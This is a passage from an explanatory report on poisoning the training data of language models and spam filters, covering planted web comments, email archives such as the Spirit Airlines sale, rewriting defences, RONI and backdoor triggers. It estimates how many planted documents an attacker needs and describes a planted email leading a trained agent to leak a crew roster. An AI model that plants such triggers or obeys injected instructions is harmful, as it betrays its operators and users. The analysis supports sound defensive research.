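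Whether a planted comment survives also depends on when the page was crawled. When Dolma 3's makers found several near-identical documents, they kept the most recently crawled one. A comment added to an old page can therefore cause the poisoned copy to replace years of clean ones, although a clean copy can replace it in turn if the site's owner deletes the comment and the crawler comes back.

### Other pipelines

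HALFLIFE's figure could be very different for another developer. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 1,904 raw responses from Common Crawl's 2026 collections through its own reconstructions of three data-cleaning pipelines. The C4 reconstruction kept 15.3% of the responses, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%.

These rates are for pages of all kinds, and the DCLM rate is imprecise because it is based on about four surviving pages. If pages with comments survive cleaning at the same rate as the average page, and extraction keeps 71.9% of the comments, as it did for Dolma 3, an attacker would need between 2,000 and 4,000 comments to get 250 documents into C4 or FineWeb, and more than 170,000 to get them into DCLM.

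Part of the difference comes from text extraction. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three extraction programs on the same crawled pages, with identical filters applied afterward. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so with only one extractor. DCLM uses Resiliparse, FineWeb uses Trafilatura and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses jusText. A planted comment could therefore reach one of these corpora and miss the others because of a choice unrelated to security. Li and colleagues recommend running several extractors and keeping every page that survives with any of them, which yields up to 71% more tokens. Following this advice would presumably let in more planted comments too.

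Some extractors can leave out comments. Trafilatura's documentation describes a setting that includes or excludes the comment section under an article. *RefinedGAW* (2026) switched comments off for its German academic corpus, which should prevent most poisoning through comments in any model trained on that corpus. Some comments might still get in if the extractor mistook them for part of the article.

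*FLUX* (2026) describes a filter that deletes bad lines and keeps the rest of the document, whereas DCLM usually accepts or rejects whole documents. The effect on the estimate is hard to predict, because a line filter could remove a planted comment from a page that a document filter would have accepted, but it could also keep one on a messy page that a document filter would have rejected.

Stricter quality filtering may not reliably reduce poison either. *Gaperon* (2025) found that keeping only the top 5% of documents by DCLM's classifier would make test questions that had leaked into web text about 20 times more common in the training data, because the classifier ranks that kind of text highly. *The Digital Poisoners*, an informal count that Brandizzi published on a blog, reports something similar for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It found 30 of the network's pages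 per million documents in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron data and 2 per million in the low-quality part. A single blog post is weak evidence, and it counted whole news pages, not comments.

These pipelines are all public, but the largest AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish their filters, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.13% is high or low for them.

### Why advertisements fail

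Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on ads and found that they fail at the second stage, because the captured page doesn't contain the advertiser's text. Ads would otherwise seem an easier way to put text on other people's websites. Most online ads reach a page through automated exchanges, where anyone with money can bid for a slot and the site's owner doesn't approve each ad.

A page's source code contains only an empty container for the ad and a script. An auction picks an ad to fill the container only when someone opens the page in a browser and the script runs. Common Crawl saves the source code without running scripts, so it saves the empty container. The researchers checked more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages. Of the slots, 92.9% were empty containers like this, a few were image banners, and none contained a text ad.

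Some crawlers load pages in a full browser and run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one and recorded 40,746 ad slots. Most slots now held an ad, but three-quarters of them showed it in a frame served from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself. The researchers read this text and found stray pieces of script and topic suggestions that Google shows in unsold slots, but nothing an advertiser had written.

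This separation exists for reasons unrelated to AI training, but it happens to protect training data. DFRLab found the same effect while studying Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms. Many of those sites load their articles with scripts, and the Common Crawl copies that DFRLab checked did not contain the article text.

Paid placement can still work if the text is in the page's own source code. The Glassbridge sites also carried paid press releases in plain form, and Common Crawl stored those in full. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and directly sold banners from their analysis because the site's owner approves each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. Their negative result therefore applies to ads sold through exchanges and is little evidence about sponsored articles.

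### What a rewriting model removes

Graf and colleagues also measured how much planted text remains when a language model rewrites the corpus before training. They put each of the four kinds of poison from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* into more than 250 documents that had already passed every filter, then split the documents into passages of at most 225 words. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

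| Planted text | Documents | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, then random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger, then a word-for-word repeat of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger, then a harmful answer | 300 | Trigger in 6.7%, answer in 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The third row matters most for backdoors. The rewriting model usually kept the substance of the harmful answer but dropped the trigger, a meaningless string that doesn't belong in encyclopedic prose. Without the trigger, a model can't learn from the document to produce the behaviour only in response to that cue. It might still learn the harmful content, but then the effect would appear for everyone and the developer could find it with ordinary tests. The other triggers the researchers tried survived about as rarely or even more rarely.

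If a developer rewrote the entire corpus this way, the inclusion probability for a working backdoor of this type would be at most 0.13% × 6.7%, or about 0.009%. An attacker would then need roughly 95,000 comments on pages with comment sections to get 250 documents through, up from 6,300. Neither figure accounts for moderation. The protection disappears if the developer also trains on the original pages, because they still contain the trigger. The test covers only one rewriting model with one instruction, so a different model, or an instruction to stay closer to the source, might preserve more triggers.

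Rewriting is much less effective against planted opinions. About two-thirds of the claims survived, though only about half of those kept their question-and-answer form. A sentence that praises one aircraft maker over another is fluent, ordinary prose, so a model told to paraphrase it will usually keep the claim.

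## Spam filters that learn from the mail they receive

If a spam filter learns from its owner's mail, anyone who knows the owner's address can send it a training example, and the filter may retrain on that example within days. A planted web comment, by contrast, has to get past several cleaning steps before a model trains on it. Spam filters are therefore probably the oldest case of passive poisoning by email, and people were discussing the problem long before developers began buying email archives to train language models.

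Many of these filters follow ideas that the programmer Paul Graham published in 2002. They count the words in mail already marked as spam or legitimate, then use those counts to classify new mail. By 2004 the computer scientist Ed Felten had noticed that this lets spammers help train the filters, as Boing Boing (2004) reported. A spammer could scatter a chosen word through junk mail and let users mark it as spam. The filters would then treat that word as a sign of spam in anyone's mail.

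The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested a version of this by adding common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which diluted the counts for real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 ordinary spam messages through, or about 3,400 each. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". An attack that took much less effort appeared two years later.

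### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

P_S(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score is 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail, 1 for a word found only in spam, and ½ for a word equally common in both.

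A word seen only once or twice would get an extreme score on very little evidence, so SpamBayes pulls each score toward a default value x:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P_S(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s is the weight given to the default. Once a word has appeared in dozens of emails, the default hardly matters.

SpamBayes gives each new message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of at most 150 of its words, chosen because their scores are furthest from ½. With the standard settings, it labels a message legitimate if the message scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

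### What 101 emails did to the filter

Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write whatever he likes in the body of an email but can't choose its headers, and the filter always learns his messages as spam, which is a realistic restriction because they are spam. He wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people turn it off and see his advertisements.

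Under the filter's formulas, adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and a message's score never falls when one of its words becomes more suspicious. Extra words can therefore only help the attacker. An attacker who knows only the language of the victim's mail can best approximate the ideal attack by sending the whole dictionary, which the researchers call a dictionary attack.

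The table shows the effect on three words, using invented counts. The training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails that each contain all three words. The scores use x = 0.5 and s = 1.

| Word | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| quarterly | 60 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
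| scaffolding | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

For "quarterly", the raw score before the attack is 5 / (5 + 60), or about 0.08. Afterward the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and the formula gives

5,000 × 106 / (5,000 × 106 + 5,101 × 60) ≈ 0.63

The spam score of a common word like "thanks" barely changes, because thousands of emails already contain it and the attack adds only 101 more. The attack does most of its damage to less common words, such as the vocabulary of someone's job, which had been the filter's best evidence that a message was legitimate.

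The researchers tested this attack on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on mailboxes at the energy company Enron. The most effective practical version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When 101 of these attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary with 98,568 words did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings common in email.

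The 1% is a share of messages, and these messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 of the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set. At that ratio, 101 of them would make up about three-quarters of the tokens in the poisoned set. The 1% therefore isn't directly comparable to poison rates from language-model experiments, which are usually shares of tokens.

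Soon after the study appeared, Mason (2008) raised the question of size in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list. He had worked on the 2004 experiment with common words and wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. If the limit were 300 words (an invented number), an attacker would need about 30,000 emails to put each of the 90,000 Usenet words into 101 of them. Even then the attack would be weaker, because the extra emails would increase N_S and make each word look rarer in spam.

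In a later experiment with attack emails of normal length, *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) trained a simpler word-counting filter on 8,000 legitimate and 7,977 spam emails, then added fake spam made of words typical of legitimate mail. The filter's accuracy dropped rapidly only after more than about 20,000 attack emails had been added, two and a half times the amount of real spam. The comparison with the 101 emails in the 2008 study is rough because the two filters work differently, but it suggests that the low count in that study depended heavily on the size of each email.

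### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows what the victim is about to receive can poison the filter with far fewer words. Suppose a company expects bids for a contract, and one bidder wants his rivals' bids marked as spam. He sends the company junk mail containing the names of his rivals, their products and their employees. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, while other mail arrives more or less as before. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack.

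The test used a mailbox of 5,000 emails, with 20 legitimate emails as targets. When 300 attack emails each contained about 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attacker can miss many of the words and still succeed because the scores of the words he includes rise sharply, while the scores of those he omits fall only slightly.

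An attacker can easily guess the words of an expected message if it follows a public template. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017), in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, used this to attack an online election run on Helios, a voting system that can email voters their invitations. An international association of cryptographers has used Helios to elect its board. They took keywords from the Helios email templates and put them into spam. Training on this spam could easily make Bogofilter, another filter based on Graham's ideas, suppress genuine Helios messages. A voter might never notice that an invitation was missing, and the election's organisers would see no fault in their own system.

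This was a feasibility test that fed emails directly to the filter and assumed the victim would mark every attack email as spam. However, some filters can train without the victim labelling any mail. Bogofilter has an optional setting that adds each message it classifies to its training data. Its documentation warns that mistakes can then spread, since each misclassified message trains the filter with the wrong label.

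### Testing a message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how each new message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. The procedure draws a small training set of 20 emails and a separate test set of 50 emails whose correct labels are known. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the test set. It repeats this with five different draws and rejects the message if adding it made the filter substantially worse on average.

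In the first trial, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. The researchers could therefore set a threshold that separated the two groups, but they chose it after seeing both, and a larger set of ordinary spam might have included some messages on the wrong side.

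That happened in the same group's larger follow-up test. RONI still caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected about 3% of the training mail that wasn't part of the attack. The share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, although it got better at recognising spam. Training took about a hundred times as long, because the procedure had to train several filters to evaluate each message. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from.

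RONI did poorly against focused attacks. An email aimed at one future bid barely worsens how the filter classifies a random sample of old mail, so RONI has little to detect. In the follow-up, RONI removed only 7% of attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

The second defence in the 2008 study changed the filter's thresholds without correcting the poisoned scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. SpamBayes can then set new thresholds by training on half its mail and scoring the other half. With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack emails were only 1% of the mail, it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort through it themselves.

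Miller and colleagues addressed a different weakness of RONI, its need for a trustworthy set of labelled mail to test against. Their defence lets the filter build two word profiles for spam instead of one. A statistical test checks whether the second profile improves the fit to the data enough to justify the extra complexity. Poison made of innocent words differs from real spam, so it tends to collect in its own profile, which the filter then discards.

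Accuracy stayed at around 90% when the attack came during retraining, even with large numbers of attack emails. The method also worked when the first training set was already poisoned, but mainly against strong attacks. Miller and colleagues left open how to handle an attacker who poisons both the spam and the legitimate examples, or changes in spam that aren't part of an attack but also produce a second profile. They also didn't test the method on attacks aimed at a single expected message.

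### False reports to Gmail

The experiments so far ran on stored mail, but Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes attacks on a working service. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

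These groups wanted to get their own mail into inboxes, the opposite of what a dictionary attack achieves. They also needed more access than someone who only sends email. A sender normally supplies only the text, and the recipient's filter or its owner supplies the label, but these attackers supplied labels too, presumably through accounts they controlled. Such accounts are not very hard to get, since Bursztein also describes busy black markets for them.

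Bursztein saw the reports from inside the company, so his account is better evidence of real attempts than an outsider could gather. But he doesn't say how much the attempts changed the filter, or whether any succeeded. Gmail also combined its trained classifiers with other systems, including one that tracks senders' reputations, so shifting one classifier might not have been enough to deliver the spam.

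He recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute. Before releasing a retrained filter, the operator should compare its classifications with the old filter's on the same traffic. The new filter should also pass a fixed test made of known attacks and normal mail. These checks resemble RONI, but the operator tests a whole new version of the filter instead of each message. This takes far less computation, though a failed test would not by itself identify the bad examples.

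Bursztein also describes attackers reporting legitimate content to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He advises operators to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

### A damaged filter and a filter with a backdoor

Neither dictionary attacks nor the false reports to Gmail depend on a secret trigger. A dictionary attack worsens a filter's overall performance, so users notice when ordinary mail disappears and can retrain the filter or switch it off. Spammers sent the false reports to shift Gmail's boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour.

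The focused attack comes closer to a backdoor, because the filter behaves almost normally until a message with certain words arrives. But the victim's legitimate correspondents would use those words anyway, and the attacker can only get their messages blocked. He can't use the same method to get his own spam through the filter. The filter learns his emails as spam, so any secret phrase he put in them would become a sign of spam.

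To get later spam through, an attacker would need the filter to be trained on emails that contain his phrase and are labeled legitimate. Nelson and colleagues excluded this case from their experiments but noted that it could allow more powerful attacks. A single rare word would still probably not be enough against a filter like SpamBayes, which uses up to 150 words to score a message.

Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, planted a backdoor that lets spam through. Their filter was a neural network that reads an email's words in order. The trigger was a quotation at the end of the message, where many people put one. They added it to 10% of the spam in the training set, about 73 emails, and relabeled those emails as legitimate.

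The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of two quotations, trying the attack once per spam email in each run. On average, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one quotation and 99.4% with the other. Filters trained on clean data let through 12% and 25% of the same messages, so most of the attack's success came from the backdoor. The poisoned filters classified normal mail correctly 97.9% of the time, slightly more often than the clean ones.

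But in this study the attacker trains the filter himself and supplies it to a small business that can't afford to build its own. He can choose both the emails and their labels, which an ordinary sender can't do. The experiment shows that a filter can learn a backdoor from a few dozen examples, but not that anyone could plant one by sending mail. Roychoudhury and Veldanda say the threat may not apply to large providers such as Google and Microsoft, which train their own filters. They also mention a route that needs less control, in which a business trains its own filter on mail that a third party has collected.

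RONI and Bursztein's fixed test both check whether a filter has become worse at classifying known mail. Because a backdoored filter's accuracy is otherwise unchanged, it would pass both tests unless the known mail happened to include the trigger.

### Filters built on language models

Newer filters often start from a pretrained language model and train it further on labelled email. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) built such filters from GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. Filters trained and tested on the Enron emails were about 99% accurate, but when the training mail came from a mailing list for linguists, accuracy on the Enron emails fell to 78% for GPT-2 and 70% for BERT. Tang and Li reported that the filters were vulnerable to data poisoning, but they planted nothing in the training data, so their results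 show instead that a filter needs training mail similar to the mail it will judge.

Tang and Li's other attack added words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages, without changing the training data. Every spam message got past the filters when the words were at the very beginning, but only about 2% to 5% of the Enron spam did when they were at the end. Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way language models use earlier text as context. A simpler explanation is that their filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message, so words added at the beginning may have pushed most of the original spam text past that limit.

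Two other studies involve real poisoning, but not of mail filters. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), an outsider with no access to the model contributes training examples to a language-model classifier. He adds trigger phrases to 3% of the examples and changes their labels. His position is closer to an email sender's than that of an attacker who supplies the whole model, but he still controls the labels. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes poisoned language models that misclassify security alerts. Classifying alerts is much like sorting mail.

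None of these experiments tests whether a stranger could plant a backdoor in a language-model filter only by sending it email. That would depend largely on how the filter gets its labels. If it retrains on its own verdicts, as Bogofilter can, it automatically labels as legitimate any innocent-looking message it lets into the inbox. If people check the labels, the sender has to fool them too. If the operator uses a language model to classify messages without retraining it, a hostile email can't poison the filter, though it could still work as a prompt injection.

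## Email archives as training data for language models

Mail that gets past a spam filter can sit in a mailbox for years. Developers of language models now pay for email archives, so a stranger's message could enter a model's training data long after it was sent, without ever appearing on the web. How easily that could happen depends on whose mail the developer collects.

Public mailing lists are the most open, since anyone can usually join and post. Many lists publish their messages as web pages, as the SpamBayes list did with Mason's message from 2008. Crawlers collect these pages like any others, so the measurements of planted web text are a better guide here than evidence about private mail.

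Some email archives closed long ago. The Enron mailboxes used in the spam-filter experiments are also part of the Pile corpus. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, so nobody can send a new message to that archive.

A company can also fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on the customers' questions and employees' replies in its own support mail. If the model learns to predict only the replies, an outsider can put an odd phrase in his questions, but he would have to get employees to repeatedly answer them the way he wants. That makes support mail harder to poison than a corpus in which the model learns to predict every word.

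Providers of consumer mailboxes already hold their users' mail, so they wouldn't have to buy it. A commentator quoted by PhocusWire pointed out that Google handles billions of private messages in Gmail, but this isn't evidence that Google trains language models on them. A provider may use mail to improve its spam filter without using it to train its chatbot, so a promise about one use doesn't cover the other.

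### A market for the records of closed companies

Closed companies are a newer source. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* names SimpleClosure as a firm that helps failed startups sell their old code, chats and emails to AI companies. Shao (2026) reported in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that Micro1, a startup that supplies training data, claimed in a court filing to have completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days. The filing didn't identify the sellers, prices or customers, and Micro1 was trying to win a sale at the time, so the number deserves some caution.

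Shao found no reliable average price for a failed company's data. Turing, another supplier, has bought the code of five to ten failed startups for an average in the tens of thousands of dollars, according to its chief executive. The largest figure in the article is Micro1's offer of $12.5 million for Spirit Airlines' records.

### How the Spirit Airlines sale went

Outsiders know more about the Spirit sale than about most others because it went through a public court. On 14 August 2026, the airline notified the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York that Google had won an online auction with a bid of $10 million. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) describes the filing (docket entry 1463 in case 25-11897) in detail. Mercor, which also supplies training data, placed the backup bid of $7.5 million. PhocusWire reports that Mercor had offered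 $10 million if it could remove the personal details itself, but the sellers chose to have an outside party remove them. Micro1 made its higher offer in September, with extra privacy promises, but Google remained the buyer.

The political objections were about privacy. On 8 October, 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt the deal (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). They argued that a dataset without names and email addresses may still not be anonymous. If the companies went ahead, the lawmakers wanted them to consult former employees about cleaning the data, leave out as much employee information as possible, limit how Google could use the data, and arrange an independent confidentiality review. Google replied that it was not looking to buy personal information.

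Three days before the letter, a court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended approval with passengers' personal information excluded, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers raise alarm at Google plan to acquire Spirit Airlines data*. Her review covered risks to the airline's customers but not to employees or third parties, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026).

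On 10 November, the flight attendants' union announced in *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, 2026) that the objectors had withdrawn their objections the night before. A week later, the judge approved the sale from the bench. On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that the court had not yet entered the written order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer. The union's withdrawal takes effect only once the court enters an order that closely matches the agreed terms. Google had probably not trained on any of Spirit's email as of 18 November.

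### Where strangers' text sits in the archive

The August filing's asset list includes 100 million emails from 80,000 Microsoft accounts, dating from 2018, and 500 million records from the chat program Teams. Head Topics' *Google Wanted Spirit Airlines Data*, a repost of a WIRED report, gives 1.99 billion emails and dates the records to 1986. In the August list, only the personnel records go back that far. The lower count is probably safer, since the lawmakers also used it, but a later inventory might have found more.

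At 100 million emails, the average account holds 1,250 messages from about eight years, or less than one per working day. Many accounts presumably belonged to people who rarely used them or soon left. But the low average could also mean that Spirit deleted much of its mail. That would matter to an attacker, whose message has to remain in the mailbox until the sale.

The August terms exclude the records in which the public wrote to the airline most often, including 15.8 million customer-service chats, 1.4 million survey responses and several hundred thousand complaints. However, outsiders also write much of what the terms include, such as invoices, recruiting documents, contract drafts and ordinary email. The November agreement narrowed the employee records further, so some recruiting documents may no longer be in the sale.

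Under the contracts, the buyer takes the data as is. Spirit guarantees that it owns the data and has the right to sell it, but not that the data is accurate or complete. The buyer can pass the cleaned data on to others who accept the same privacy terms, and PPC Land found no limit in the August drafts on the number of such transfers. A planted email could therefore reach developers who never dealt with Spirit and don't know which company the text came from.

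### Following one message

An attacker who sends email can choose the recipient, but his message still has to meet several conditions before a model learns from it.

For a poisoned email to end up in the training data, the recipient's mail system has to deliver it without putting it in the junk folder. One ordinary-looking message has a good chance of getting through, but thousands from the same sender probably don't. The message then has to stay in the mailbox. Employees delete mail, and many companies delete it automatically after a set time, although a copy may survive if somebody quoted the message in a reply or forwarded it.

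Next, the company has to export that mailbox, including the folder with the message. Cleaning and deduplication then have to leave the planted text intact. Deduplication would remove most identical emails, but it might miss copies quoted inside different replies. Finally, the developer has to train on the text.

The following illustration uses invented probabilities. It shows how the conditions combine and doesn't estimate the real risk.

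| Condition | Invented chance | Left of 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| The mail system delivers the message and doesn't junk it | 50% | 5,000 |
| The message is still there at the time of export | 40% | 2,000 |
| The export includes its mailbox and folder | 80% | 1,600 |
| Privacy cleaning leaves the trigger and payload intact | 90% | 1,440 |
| Deduplication and other filters keep it | 50% | 720 |

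With these numbers, 7.2% of messages survive, so an attacker would need about 3,500 messages to get 250 documents, the number from Souly and colleagues' experiment, into the training text.

But the table leaves out two conditions that apply to the archive as a whole. The company has to sell its mail to an AI developer, and the developer has to train on the text of the emails. Suppose the chances of these are 2% and 50%, so the chance of both is 1%. An attacker who sends 3,500 messages to one company then has a 1% chance of getting about 250 documents into training and a 99% chance of getting none.

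Sending ten times as many messages to the same company wouldn't raise that 1%. The attacker would have to write to many companies instead. If he sent 3,500 messages to each of 100 companies and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one archive reached a model would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and he would have sent 350,000 messages.

A spam filter that recognises one poisoned message is likely to catch the rest, so a single company may receive either most of the messages or hardly any.

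A public bankruptcy would improve the attacker's odds. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, almost a year before the auction, and the court approved the bidding rules 53 days before the auction. Someone following the case could have guessed that the airline's records would soon be for sale, much as an attacker can predict when the next copy of Wikipedia will begin. If the invented chance of a sale rises from 2% to 60%, the combined chance rises from 1% to 30%. However, the attacker would have less time, and a buyer could exclude late messages by taking only mail from before the bankruptcy filing.

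Real measurements could change any of these numbers greatly. None of the experiments described so far traced an email from a mailbox through to its effect on a language model's weights. Nelson and colleagues' filter only counted words, Graf and colleagues planted web comments, and Chang and colleagues did not train a model.

There is much less direct evidence for this attack than for poisoned image lists. The Spirit sale makes the early steps plausible, and experiments with other text make the learning step plausible, but the connection between them is an inference. A researcher could test that connection by sending harmless marked messages to volunteers' mailboxes, having a commercial firm clean the export, and training a small model on the result.

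### Whether privacy cleaning would remove the poison

A firm called Tonic AI has to remove details that could identify people from Spirit's email before Google receives it, according to Head Topics. This may not stop a planted email, which doesn't need to contain any personal details.

The effect probably depends on the trigger. If the trigger looks like a person's name or an account number, the cleaning may well replace it. The August contracts also require the cleaning to preserve the links between records, so that two records about the same person still match. One way is to use the same substitute for a name wherever it appears.

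In that case, all the poisoned emails would contain the same substitute, and a model could still learn to connect it with the payload. But the attacker wouldn't know the substitute and so couldn't trigger the backdoor, though someone else might trigger it by accident.

A trigger made of ordinary words would be more likely to survive. The August contracts call for removing or transforming pieces of data, which suggests editing particular details rather than completely rewriting each message. A complete rewrite might remove more triggers, as it did in Graf and colleagues' test, but the rest of a planted email could still survive.

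Google also has a reason to want light cleaning. It can withdraw from the purchase if the cleaning reduces the assets by more than 8%, according to Head Topics. This suggests that neither side expects the cleaning to discard most of the archive. More than 8% of planted emails could still be removed, because the limit may not count individual emails and Google could accept a larger loss.

The August terms let Google, the buyer, choose the firm that would clean the data and required Google to pay for the work. TNW's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* asked who would audit it. Shepardson's *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* reported that the November agreement added an independent agent, chosen in consultation with the unions, to review the cleaned data. That agent checks whether someone could still identify people,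 so a fluent message containing a strange phrase could pass.

Micro1's rival offer would have given an independent reviewer a 1% sample of the cleaned records, which might have included planted text that the reviewer didn't notice. If the sample were random and the archive contained 250 poisoned emails, the chance of it including at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if the archive held 100 million emails, the reviewer would have a million to read, and two or three of them would be poisoned. A reviewer looking for personal details would have no reason to flag those.

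Privacy cleaning may make poisoned messages harder to trace because it removes the sender's name and address, which are the best evidence that a message came from a stranger. Google has also agreed not to try to identify people in the data. If it later found a suspicious message, it might have to ask Spirit's estate to look up the original, and the estate may keep copies only to wind down the business or comply with the law.

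### When the archive becomes a simulated office

Google hasn't said publicly how it would train on the emails. Its spokesperson told ITPro only that the data could help improve its products and AI models. The company could train a model to predict the text, or use the archive to build a simulated office for training agents. Micro1 helps build such environments, and its founder argues that real records make the agents' training more like actual work.

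The archive's size is a reason to take the second use seriously. At an assumed 200 tokens per email, 100 million emails would contain 20 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of Dolma 3's final mix. That would add little to a large pretraining corpus, but it would be plenty of material for simulating a realistic office.

In a simulation, the email is part of what the agent reads, and training changes the probability of what the agent does next. A simple version of the update is proportional to

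A · ∇_θ log p_θ(action | task, email)

where θ stands for the weights and A measures how much better or worse than average the attempt scored. When A is positive, training makes the action more likely in that situation, and when A is negative, less likely. The email appears only as a condition, so the model isn't trained to reproduce its words.

Suppose an agent has to find a replacement for a sick pilot, and one of the emails it reads contains a planted instruction to send the crew roster to an outside address. If the scoring program deducts points for leaking data, training teaches the agent to ignore such instructions, so the planted email makes it more secure. If the program checks only whether the flight has a pilot, the leak doesn't lower the agent's score, and training may leave its tendency to obey such instructions roughly unchanged.

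Training becomes dangerous if the scoring program rewards the agent for obeying the email. This could happen if the developer generates tasks automatically from the archive and one of them tells the agent to handle every request in an inbox. The program would then count the stranger's request as part of the job, and training would strengthen the behaviour each time the agent carried it out. A prompt injection in a practice run could thus cause a lasting change in the weights.

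The number of planted documents is also a poor measure of how much poisoned text an agent reads in a simulation. The agent might read the same email in thousands of attempts at a task, or never open the mailbox that contains it. An attacker who wrote the message years earlier also could not have known what the agent's task would be.

Some developers may combine the two methods by saving an agent's successful attempts and training the next model to imitate them. The next model is then trained to predict the agent's actions, including any that a planted email caused. It is also trained to predict the email itself if the developer uses the whole record of the attempt rather than only the agent's side.

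## How many poisoned documents it takes for a model to learn a trigger

The estimates above for Wikipedia edits, planted comments and emails assume that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents. That number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025. They planted the same simple backdoor in models of different sizes, and 250 documents were enough for every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

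Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000.

### Why a rare trigger is easy to learn

Suppose a string appears n times in a corpus, and nonsense follows it k of those times. If the model gives nonsense a probability of q after that string, its total loss at those places is

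−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = k/n, so the best prediction is the share of cases in which nonsense followed. The table shows that share for three possible triggers, using invented counts. Each trigger appears in 250 poisoned documents, where nonsense always follows it, and in some ordinary text.

| Trigger | Ordinary uses | Followed by nonsense | Ordinary uses in a corpus 20 times larger | Followed by nonsense |
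|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up string | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| An unusual surname | 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| The word "however" | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 20,000,000 | 0.001% |

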